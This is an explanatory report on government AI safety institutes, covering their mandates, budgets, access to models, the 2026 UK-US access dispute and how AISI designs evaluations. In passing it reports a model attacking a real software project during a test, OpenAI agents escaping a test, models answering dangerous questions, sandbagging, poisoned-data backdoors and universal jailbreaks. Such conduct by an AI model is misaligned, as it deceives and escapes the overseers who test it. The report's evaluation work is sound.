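# Government AI safety institutes: how they test models, build tools and fund research

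## What government AI safety institutes are and do

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced artificial intelligence. The UK and the US founded the first two in November 2023. Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, India and Australia followed over roughly the next two years, and the European Union gave comparable work to an office inside the European Commission. The British and American bodies have since dropped the word "safety" from their names, but "AI safety institute" is still the general term.

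Government AI safety institutes measure what AI models can do and how well their safeguards work, and they build the tests and software needed to do so. Some also fund researchers outside government. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of the few that do all three. It says it tests leading models before and after release, gives away testing software such as Inspect, and has more than £15 million to award in grants.

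### The vocabulary of testing

The basic unit of the institutes' work is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what safeguards can stop it from doing. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. One example is DualChem, which Scale AI developed with the US institute. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which generally got half the questions right, while the best got about two-thirds. Scale also found that when models recognised a question as potentially dangerous, they mostly answered it anyway.

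One set of questions can measure both a model's ability and its restraint. To judge how much danger the model adds, an evaluator also has to know what a person could have managed without it. The difference the model makes is known as uplift. It is hard to measure, so the US institute has drafted a guide on the subject. NIST, the institute's parent agency, has opened the draft to public comment until February 2027.

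An agent is a model that works through many steps using tools such as a command line. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave the example of an agent that books a flight, where checking only whether the booking exists will miss a serious mistake made along the way. Evaluators therefore need the transcript, the full record of the model's messages and actions. Because an agent with a command line can do damage, they run its commands in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep those commands from reaching any other machine.

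Most of the strongest models run only on computers that their developers control, so an institute needs the developer's permission to test one before release. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so an institute can test it without permission once it is out, but nobody can recall it if the results are bad. Open-weight models trail closed ones by less than they used to. The AI Security Institute found that on cyber tasks, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. By testing a closed model, an institute therefore also gets a few months' warning of what anyone may be able to download.

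### From a taskforce to the AI Security Institute

The British body began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, under the technology investor Ian Hogarth. It was a small team with a temporary brief to get people who understood the newest models into government quickly. In November 2023, at the time of the international AI summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned it into a permanent AI Safety Institute. Hogarth still chairs it. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a separate agency.

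The institute took its present name, the AI Security Institute, on 14 February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit crimes like fraud, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its work seems to have changed less than the new name suggests. The research areas it now lists start with cyber misuse, but they also include alignment (whether AI systems reliably behave as people intend), control (how to oversee systems that do not), the influence of AI on people's views, and the resilience of society as AI spreads.

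### Three names for the US centre

The American body started as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* traces it to November 2023 and President Biden's executive order on AI. Its job then was to assess risks, publish safety benchmarks and bring interested parties together in a consortium.

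On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described the new centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research. Its evaluations would focus on national security. Its new mandate also included assessing foreign adversaries' AI systems, which involves checking them for hidden backdoors, and resisting foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome.

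The institute continued testing models after it was renamed. Under its first name, it tested a model before release with its British counterpart, and under its second, it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to NIST's news archive. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them of unreleased models.

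The third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), came in autumn 2026. Its legal basis is Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 and the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The Federal Register printed it on 2 October, at 91 Fed. Reg. 63129. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" on websites and in reports and other non-statutory documents. The new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, and only Congress can change that.

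The exact date of the centre's own name change is harder to establish. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* quotes NIST's announcement that it was updating its communications "as directed". NIST's general topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), was last edited on 30 September, the day after the order was signed. The centre's new name had appeared in the press by 12 October, in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, so the renaming took place within two weeks of the order.

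The mandate barely changed this time. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six tasks that are in substance those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". One of the few other differences concerns voluntary standards. The 2025 text, as reproduced by SSTI, a US organisation that follows innovation policy, named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner on them, while the current text mentions only NIST staff.

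Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 mattered more to the work. It told agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to models before release, as Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes. According to CNA, the centre has a part in that framework.

### The institutes side by side

In the table below, the UK and US rows describe late 2026. The rows for the other national institutes describe the arrangements each government made when it founded its institute or soon after, and the EU row follows the EU's AI Act of 2024. Canada's institute and the second version of the US institute both use the acronym CAISI but have no organisational connection.

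| Body | Parent | Legal power over developers | Tests, tools and grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None of its own | Tests models before and after release; publishes tools; awards grants |
| US: CAISSI | NIST, Department of Commerce | None of its own | Tests models under voluntary agreements; publishes guidance and helps build benchmarks; no grant-making among its six tasks |
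| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | None of its own | Joins tests with other institutes; funds outside research through the research organisation CIFAR |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | None of its own; advises regulators | Monitors and tests models and shares the findings |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None of its own | Publishes guides to evaluation and testing software; joins tests with other institutes |
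| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, with the government's digital agency | None of its own | Helps lead joint tests; the digital agency launched an open testing toolkit, Moonshot |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, under the science ministry | None of its own; the ministry enforces the country's AI law | Evaluates models and researches methods |
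| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute | IndiaAI Mission, under the electronics and IT ministry | None of its own | Works through universities and other partners, which receive funding to build tools |
| EU: AI Office | European Commission | Carries out the Commission's powers under the AI Act | May evaluate models by law; develops evaluation methods and benchmarks |

The national bodies differ most in whether they fund outside research. The UK, Canada and India do so in some form, but the US centre has no such task. An institute's host organisation also affects what it can do. A unit inside a ministry, as in London, is close to ministers, while one inside a university or research laboratory, as in Singapore and South Korea, is closer to the researchers it wants to hire. Most of these bodies belong to an international network for joint testing.

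### Why most institutes cannot stop a release

Unlike regulators, most AI safety institutes cannot make binding rules, demand information or punish those who refuse. The Associated Press contrasts them with American car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and sets national standards. An AI safety institute tests models and sometimes publishes the results, but developers do not have to change anything in response.

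In 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Its testing centre, CAISI, had only a marginal role in those decisions, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a commentary in the AI policy publication Transformer. The centre appears to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before it went offline, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, but the outcome depended on a contest between cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders. No statute sets out the centre's responsibilities, and neither federal officials nor the companies have a legal duty to heed its findings.

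AISI also lacks direct regulatory powers, but Transformer considers it more influential because it shares its findings with regulators, works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and has a chief technology officer who also advises the prime minister on AI. This influence depends on close ties to decision-makers and could fade if personnel change.

The EU AI Office is the exception because it has enforcement powers. The AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and stricter duties on developers of the most powerful ones. The Commission, acting through the Office, may demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. It may also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever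 is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers. Developers do not need the Office's approval to release a model in Europe, and the strongest powers apply only after release.

### The case for a state tester, and the doubts

One reason for a government to run an institute that cannot compel anyone is that developers have a financial stake in the test results. The AI Security Institute bases its own case on public protection, arguing that governments have to understand the technology before they can act on its risks. A ministry that knows only what companies choose to tell it is poorly placed to do that.

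A more practical reason for governments to test models is secrecy. An evaluator needs to know how a weapon works to judge whether a model's advice on it would work, and much of that knowledge is classified. The US agreements allow for testing in classified settings with experts from several agencies, Edwards reports, and developers often hand over versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. A company probably wouldn't do that for just any outside tester. AISI's interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, where he was chief AI officer.

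A government can also keep tests that no model has been trained on. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they learn the test rather than the skill. Scale makes money building evaluations, so it has an interest in this argument, but the argument is sound because a model's score on a question from its training data is weak evidence of skill.

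The last reason, independence, is weaker. AI companies can limit a private evaluation firm's access or stop working with it, as the Associated Press notes, and much the same is true of the institutes outside the EU. A developer that dislikes an institute's findings can offer less access next time, which gives the institute a motive to be lenient.

The practical effect of relying on voluntary access is uncertain. The dozens of US evaluations show that companies do let institutes test their models. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, so at least some unwelcome results reach the public. But developers are glad to learn of such flaws before criminals do. An institute is in a weaker position if it finds that a developer should not release a model at all, because voluntary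 access gives it very little leverage.

An institute that is independent of developers can still be subject to political control. Transformer reports that in April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge of the US centre, and that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. According to CNA, there were plans by October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, which an official there defended as bringing the centre closer to where decisions on AI are made. Some observers agree that the move could bring the centre prominence and money, but critics told the Associated Press that its findings could now be softened to suit the industry.

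The centre still issues guidance on how to test models, and NIST lists an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which came out in mid-June. But this guidance does not replace reports on how particular models performed.

The role of government testers is in some doubt once companies hire their own. On the day of the renaming order, six companies signed a White House accord that commits them to using independent external auditors, according to Arnold & Porter. Logan Koepke of the civil rights nonprofit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing would then play. One plausible role is the classified work, which a private auditor cannot easily take over. Another is checking the auditors, though that is not among CAISSI's six tasks.

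## Securing staff, money, computing power and access to models

To test a model, an institute has to hire people who understand how such models work, find computers to run its tests on, and get access to the model. Money buys the computers but helps less with hiring and access, because the companies whose models the institute tests can pay the best researchers more and also own most of the strongest models.

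### Staff

AISI had about 30 technical staff in 2024. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) put the number at more than 100 in its annual report for the year to March 2026. These figures cover the researchers and engineers who write and run the tests, and exclude policy and operations staff.

Several of AISI's leaders came from the companies it tests. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, according to the AI Security Institute, and its research leaders had run teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. People with that background know how a developer trains a model and where a test is likely to miss something. They may also have friends at, or a financial interest in, the company whose model they are judging, so an institute that hires them needs rules on disclosing those ties and on when staff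 must stay out of a test.

People also move from government to AI companies. In a letter of 4 September 2026, Chi Onwurah, the chair of the science committee, objected to Matt Clifford taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while continuing to chair ARIA, a public body that funds research (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford is a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked when the government would consider such a conflict too serious to manage by recusal.

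A government that can't fill a post permanently can bring in people temporarily or contract out specific pieces of work. DSIT brings in outsiders through an exchange programme and has set up a new function to find AI specialists. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes an exercise with the security company Grey Swan that found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. Contractors can start quickly and suit one-off tasks. But much of the skill in testing is knowing why earlier tests went wrong, and the institute loses that knowledge when the contractor leaves. Sensitive work also requires security clearance, which favours permanent staff.

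Pay makes hiring difficult, because a government institute is unlikely to outbid an AI company. It now also competes with well-funded charities. In June 2026 a new nonprofit called Resolution, originally named Sequent, set out to do mathematically rigorous research on alignment, with AI systems doing part of the reasoning. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, was AISI's chief scientist until then. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the philanthropic funder's $160 million grant to Resolution is its largest ever for AI safety. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) puts the grant at about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it started as a nonprofit.

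The nonprofit Resolution explains in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that $108 million is the base grant and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. Part of the base is for grants to other researchers. Resolution says it pays well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer, though it can't match the shares that leading AI companies give their staff. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

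Irving's departure from AISI is the only clear one. Resolution's announcement does not list its staff, so it is unclear whether any colleagues followed him. Losing one person, even the chief scientist, need not do much harm to an institute with over 100 technical staff, and the research may well go faster outside government. The size of the grant is more worrying for AISI as an employer. At roughly $1.33 to the pound, the full grant is worth about £120 million, or two years of AISI's regular budget, and it goes to an organisation with a much narrower job. AISI can still offer researchers work that a charity can't easily provide, such as testing unreleased models alongside people with classified knowledge, so access to models also affects recruitment.

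### Money and computing power

The British government gave the original taskforce £100 million in 2023. AISI now has its own line in the science budget, which DSIT (2025) set at £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. This is a 9% cut in 2026/27 followed by a freeze, so the budget will buy less each year as prices and salaries rise, although DSIT described it as funding to maintain current operations. DSIT also warned that its figures were a guide and that it might move money between years and programmes.

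A year later the government changed course. On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, it announced an additional £120 million for AISI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the purposes as testing new systems, research and developing technical standards. It does not state how many years the money covers, although it specifies three years for the extra money going to another body, the AI Economics Institute. Spread over the three financial years from April 2027 to March 2030, the £120 million would add £40 million a year and bring AISI's annual budget to about £100 million. Spent in a single year, it would triple the budget for that year only, which is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff.

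The technology trade association techUK had asked for this increase before the Budget, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) calls AISI one of Britain's most credible contributions to AI internationally. The industry presumably lobbied for a bigger AISI budget because it finds the testing useful. It may also prefer AISI, which has no legal powers, to a regulator that has them.

How much computing power an institute needs depends on which models it tests. A closed model runs on the developer's machines, and the institute either pays to use it or gets free access. To run an open-weight model, retrain it or study its inner workings, the institute needs its own specialised chips or a share of someone else's. AISI has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, most of which it shares with other researchers. This includes the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers.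 The University of Bristol brought one of them, Isambard-AI, into service in July 2025. Sharing saves AISI the cost of building and running its own large machine, but a university supercomputer may be unsuitable for classified work.

Developers can also contribute free use of their models instead of money. The Treasury's package includes a new AI Biosecurity Lab, separate from AISI, which will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Credits on that scale let a lab do much more than its public budget would allow, but they make the work depend on the continued goodwill of two companies. I would count that as a serious drawback for an institute whose job is to judge those companies' models.

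The US centre is harder to compare because NIST's account of its mandate gives neither a budget nor a headcount. *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, describes AISI as the best-funded government AI body in the world, which would put the US centre behind it. The centre can borrow some of the resources it lacks, since its mandate requires it to work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies to develop and run tests.

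### What a voluntary agreement gives

Britain's agreements with developers are mostly memoranda of understanding, which record what the parties intend to do but don't bind them. The British government has signed them with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere, and Beaumont says all three include commitments to work with AISI. A minister's answer to a parliamentary question, *OpenAI* (Narayan, 2025), describes the OpenAI memorandum as voluntary and non-binding, with no commitment to spend public money. The US centre has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and said the two older ones had been updated, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

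The main benefit of testing a model before release is that the developer can fix flaws before anyone exploits them. Testers also need access early enough, because a careful test of an agent can take weeks. President Trump's June 2026 order asked developers to submit advanced models to the US government 30 days before release, the Californian broadcaster KEYT reported.

A developer can also supply a version that the public never gets. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when AISI tested the model in July 2026, the safeguards that Anthropic uses on its general-release models were off. A refusal doesn't show whether a model could have done the task, so testers turn the safeguards off to measure the full ability that a criminal would have after getting round them. A thorough evaluation needs tests both with and without safeguards,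 because they measure different things.

Institutes also get help from the developer's own staff, who know things about the model that no outsider could work out from its answers. Beaumont reports that AISI tested biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic and found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. AISI and Anthropic also studied how a small amount of corrupted training data can plant a hidden backdoor in a model. AISI's partnership with Google DeepMind, which began in late 2025, provides for shared data and joint publications. One of its subjects is whether people can catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

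Developers still decide which models to submit, how long before release, in which version and with how much help. AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, so companies have mostly agreed, and Beaumont attributes this to the quality of the testing. But outsiders can't easily tell when a company refuses. In January 2026 an MP asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had Google's Gemini 3. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government would not give a "running commentary" on which models it tests.

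The American arrangements are no more open. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports, citing three people familiar with the discussions, that only participating companies will see the details of the US testing framework. That would leave allied governments without access to them.

### The developer's interface or the institute's own machines

Testers usually reach a closed model through an interface, sending text to the developer's computers and receiving text back. They can run an open-weight model themselves. The table shows what each kind of access allows.

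| | Closed model, through the developer's interface | Open-weight model, on the institute's machines |
|---|---|---|
| When testing can start | Before release, if the developer agrees | At release, without permission |
| Safeguards | The developer decides whether to switch them off | Testers can try to remove them by retraining the model |
| Inner workings | Testers see the model's answers, and its reasoning only if the developer shows it | Testers can examine the computation behind each answer |
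| Secrecy of the test | The developer may be able to see the questions | The questions stay with the institute |
| Repeating the test | The developer may change or withdraw the model | Testers can keep an identical copy |
| Computing | The developer's machines do the work | The institute must find the chips and set the model up properly |

A scientist would choose open weights on most of these points, but the most dangerous abilities tend to appear first in closed models. An institute that studies only open models therefore learns about those abilities some months late. An institute that runs a model itself may also configure it badly. The model then performs worse than it should, and a tester who doesn't notice will report that it is safer than it is.

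Open weights are the only kind of access that a developer can't withdraw. The US centre could assess GLM-5.2 without asking its developer, Z.ai. An institute that lost its agreements with developers could continue this kind of work if it still had the staff and computing power.

### The dispute over British access in autumn 2026

In 2026 British testers began to depend on the US government, as well as on American companies, for access to models. In June, US export controls barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic said on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls, but at first only a limited group of approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5. The White House also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)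 calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026) reports that British MPs warned in July that the country's AI strategy relied on access to models that the US controls. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, the Financial Times reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of what losing that access would mean.

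Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access beforehand. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. The omission matters because Anthropic presented the model as its most advanced for biology and cybersecurity, two of the fields where AISI most wants to test what models can do.

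AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged it that month in a letter to the MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee. De Zoete wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1 at its release. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Byrne had already complained on 7 September that AISI had taken almost two months to answer the committee's request to meet (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

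Anthropic's reason for holding the model back is less certain. According to the Financial Times' source, some British officials suspected that Washington had asked it to, but nobody had confirmed this. Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper. It had said earlier that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as soon as possible.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, a Reuters story, gives Politico's sources as a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s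 new AI models*. The US official explained that the companies are American and that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg. OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House responded immediately. The evidence for the request is good because it comes from officials in two governments, though all of them spoke anonymously.

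Some accounts went beyond that evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says that AISI "won't be granted access" to the companies' new models, whereas Politico described a wait for an American review. Mint infers that Anthropic was following the request when it withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. That is plausible, but the model came out more than three weeks before Politico's story, and none of these accounts says when the request was made. They also don't establish whether AISI got access to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies released on 22 September.

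AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which is hard to reconcile with a complete ban on early access to new frontier models. Perhaps the American testers finished early enough to leave the British some time. If so, the policy makes British testers wait until the US review is over, and its effect depends on how long that review takes. If the review fills the 30 days before release, British testers get no access until the model is released.

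Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, responded on 12 October, confirming that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", The Indian Express reported. Gemini is Google's model, and Politico's story concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so it was still unclear whether those two companies had resumed sharing new models. Narayan said he was confident that AISI "will be able to test" the latest generation after talks with the US, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed" about how long any arrangement will last. Ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access more widely.

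AISI and Anthropic continued to cooperate. On 23 October they published their findings on the July test of Mythos 5, in which the model had tried to attack a real software project. But that work concerned an older model, so it is weak evidence about AISI's access to the next one.

### Voluntary or compulsory access

In a letter on 4 September, after OpenAI agents escaped from a test in July, Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering legal requirements. The case for a law is that under a voluntary system, the least cooperative developer gets the least scrutiny, and a company can skip the test for the model that worries it most. A legal duty would apply to every developer. Testers would no longer have to stay on good terms with the companies, and Parliament would know which models should have been tested.

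Legally requiring access may yield less than cooperation does. A law can require a company to open an interface to its model by a certain date, and could probably require a version without safeguards, but it can't easily make the company's engineers explain an odd result or suggest a better test. Developers would have reason to consult their lawyers before sharing anything beyond the minimum, and joint research like AISI's with Anthropic and Google DeepMind would be harder to sustain. This drawback is perhaps smaller than it looks, because companies would still want to hear about their vulnerabilities. A law could require a minimum level of access and leave further cooperation voluntary.

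The bigger weakness of a British law is that, if the reports are right, it would not have solved the problem of autumn 2026. A company under orders from Washington not to share a model could not obey a British demand for it. Britain could forbid the company to sell the model in the UK until AISI had tested it, but the company might release it there late or not at all, and AISI would still not have seen it. A law can compel a reluctant developer, but Britain needs an agreement with the American government if that government is the reluctant party. The agreement could, for instance, set a time limit on the US review and require that AISI receive the model when the review ends.

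The US has more leverage over AI developers than Britain does, even though no law requires pre-release tests. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that a White House official said in July that participation was voluntary and that the government does not approve releases. It also reported that developers would need government approval for their lists of partners. Companies had good reason to volunteer, because a month earlier the US government had taken Mythos 5 and Fable 5 away from foreign users. Britain has no similar power over American developers, so AISI has to rely on being useful to them and to the US government.

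## Designing and running an evaluation

An institute with a model to test must first decide what it wants to know, because that determines every later choice, from the kind of task to the computing bill. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes most of the steps. For example, in a test that AISI reported on 1 December 2026, three OpenAI models tried to break into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, which is a simulated computer network for testing attack or defence skills. Two of the models succeeded in every run they finished, which AISI had not expected. A mistake in setting up the range had made their task easier.

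### The risk question

AISI starts from a particular harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, because "How dangerous is this model?" is too vague to test. It maps the steps that could lead to that harm, a process it calls risk modelling. It then looks for steps where a model could help and builds tests of those abilities. Without such a map, nobody can tell how a high score on a coding test relates to the safety of, for example, a power station.

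The map also has to include the person who might do the harm. If that person is a beginner, testers should write the prompts a beginner would write, and AISI suggests taking them from recorded conversations. If the worry is a well-funded criminal group, testers should try much harder to get the model to perform as well as it can, because the group would.

An institute should also decide before testing which results would be concerning. In the long term, AISI aims to define capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that should trigger some action, and to specify which test results count as crossing each one. Setting these criteria in advance keeps testers from changing them after seeing the score, which might be tempting when a product launch depends on the result.

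Zero Energy fits OpenAI's existing threshold for "Critical" cyber risk, the company's top tier, which includes models that can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had put GPT-6.2 Astra in that tier when it launched the model in November, and according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI concluded that its own results supported the rating.

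Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The forecast was wrong but still useful, because it helps measure how far progress has exceeded professional testers' expectations.

### Choosing the type of task

AISI uses several kinds of test, and each answers a different sort of question.

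| Type of test | What testers do | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Put many questions to the model and score the answers automatically | Covers many subjects within days | Unlike real use |
| Agent tasks | Give the model tools and a task with many steps | Shows what it can do alone | A narrow task may not resemble real work |
| Cyber ranges | Give an agent a whole simulated network to attack | Shows whether it can link many steps and recover from failures | Slow to build, and simpler than most real networks |
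| Expert red teaming | Have specialists explore a scenario or pursue a goal with the model | Finds problems that nobody wrote a question about | Covers less ground, usually with one attempt per scenario |
| Human trials | Compare people who use the model with people who don't | Measures the difference the model makes | Takes weeks and needs very careful design |

In 2024 AISI tested models in three tiers. Automated tests came first and took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results were worrying or surprising, testers spent another week or two working with the model manually. AISI reserved full expert red teaming and human trials, which can take several weeks, for large jumps in ability.

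Testing in tiers is a sensible way to ration staff when a developer allows only a few weeks before release. Its weakness is that if the automated questions miss an ability, nobody runs the more labour-intensive test that would have found it. According to AISI, how well results from one tier predict results from the next is still an open scientific question.

The basic agent task for testing cyber skills is a "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. Ranges are longer and more realistic. An earlier AISI range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Its designers planted a route for the attacker to find, so testers can give a model partial credit for the steps it completes. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. Testers can't use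 a range to tell which of the best models is better once those models can finish it, so AISI built harder ones.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the main change is that the network has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports that testers gave them only that objective.

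Leaving out the planted route makes success more impressive but failure harder to interpret. If every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether the models were too weak or the network was impossible to break into. The failures of the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, are informative mainly because the two newer models found a way in.

Some headlines contrast the five months AISI spent building the range with the five hours a model took to solve it. As Thesis9 points out, this compares building a test with passing it. A fair comparison between the model and people would need human attackers working on the same network.

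### What only a human trial can measure

An automated test measures a model's output, so it can overstate or understate what people manage to do with that output in a human trial. A model may answer a laboratory problem correctly but explain the answer so badly that a beginner still fails. It may also give mediocre answers that happen to get a beginner past the one step that would have stopped them.

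Persuasion is the clearest case, because there is no answer key for whether an argument will change someone's mind. AISI published a study of persuasion in *Science* in December 2025. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain took part in three experiments with 19 language models, covering 707 political issues. Researchers measured how far people's views moved after they talked to a model, compared with a control group. Training and instructing a model to persuade made more difference than using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to the individual. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

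The first finding is about the people rather than the text, so no set of questions could have produced it. An automated fact-check could have detected the inaccuracy, but a tester relying on it might have concluded that the less accurate models were simply worse, when they were better at changing minds. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary life than in the experiments, because study participants will sit through a political conversation that many people would abandon.

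In biological trials, an institute can't ask volunteers to make a weapon. It has to choose a harmless task that needs similar skills, then show with specialists' help that success at this task predicts success at making a weapon. To measure uplift, it usually compares people who use the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search.

Human trials are too slow to run on every model, so AISI uses them to find the level of ability that should cause concern, then checks models for that level with automated tests. This works as long as people use models roughly as they did in the trial. A model that does the work itself, instead of advising someone on how to do it, needs a new trial.

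### Bringing out the model's full ability

A model's score depends partly on how well the testers use it, so they try to bring out everything it can do, which is called elicitation. They can rewrite the prompt, adjust settings such as the randomness of its answers, or give it software tools and a program that lets it retry after errors. They can also train it further on similar tasks. If its safeguards make it refuse, testers can bypass them or ask the developer to switch them off.

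Elicitation can raise a model's score legitimately, but it can also inflate it. If testers improve their prompts on the same tasks they use for the final score, the prompts may work only on those tasks. AISI therefore keeps one set of tasks for elicitation and another for testing, which is standard practice in machine learning.

If testers spend three weeks on one model and three days on another, the difference in results partly reflects their own effort. Giving every model the same setup avoids this but favours whichever model the setup happens to suit. When AISI compared open and closed models, it didn't tune its setup for the open ones, and it acknowledges that it may have slightly underestimated them, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

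A model might also deliberately perform worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has tested ten methods of detecting it in an exercise where testers had to identify the sandbagging models. If a model could sandbag undetected, better prompts and tools would not necessarily reveal the ability it was hiding.

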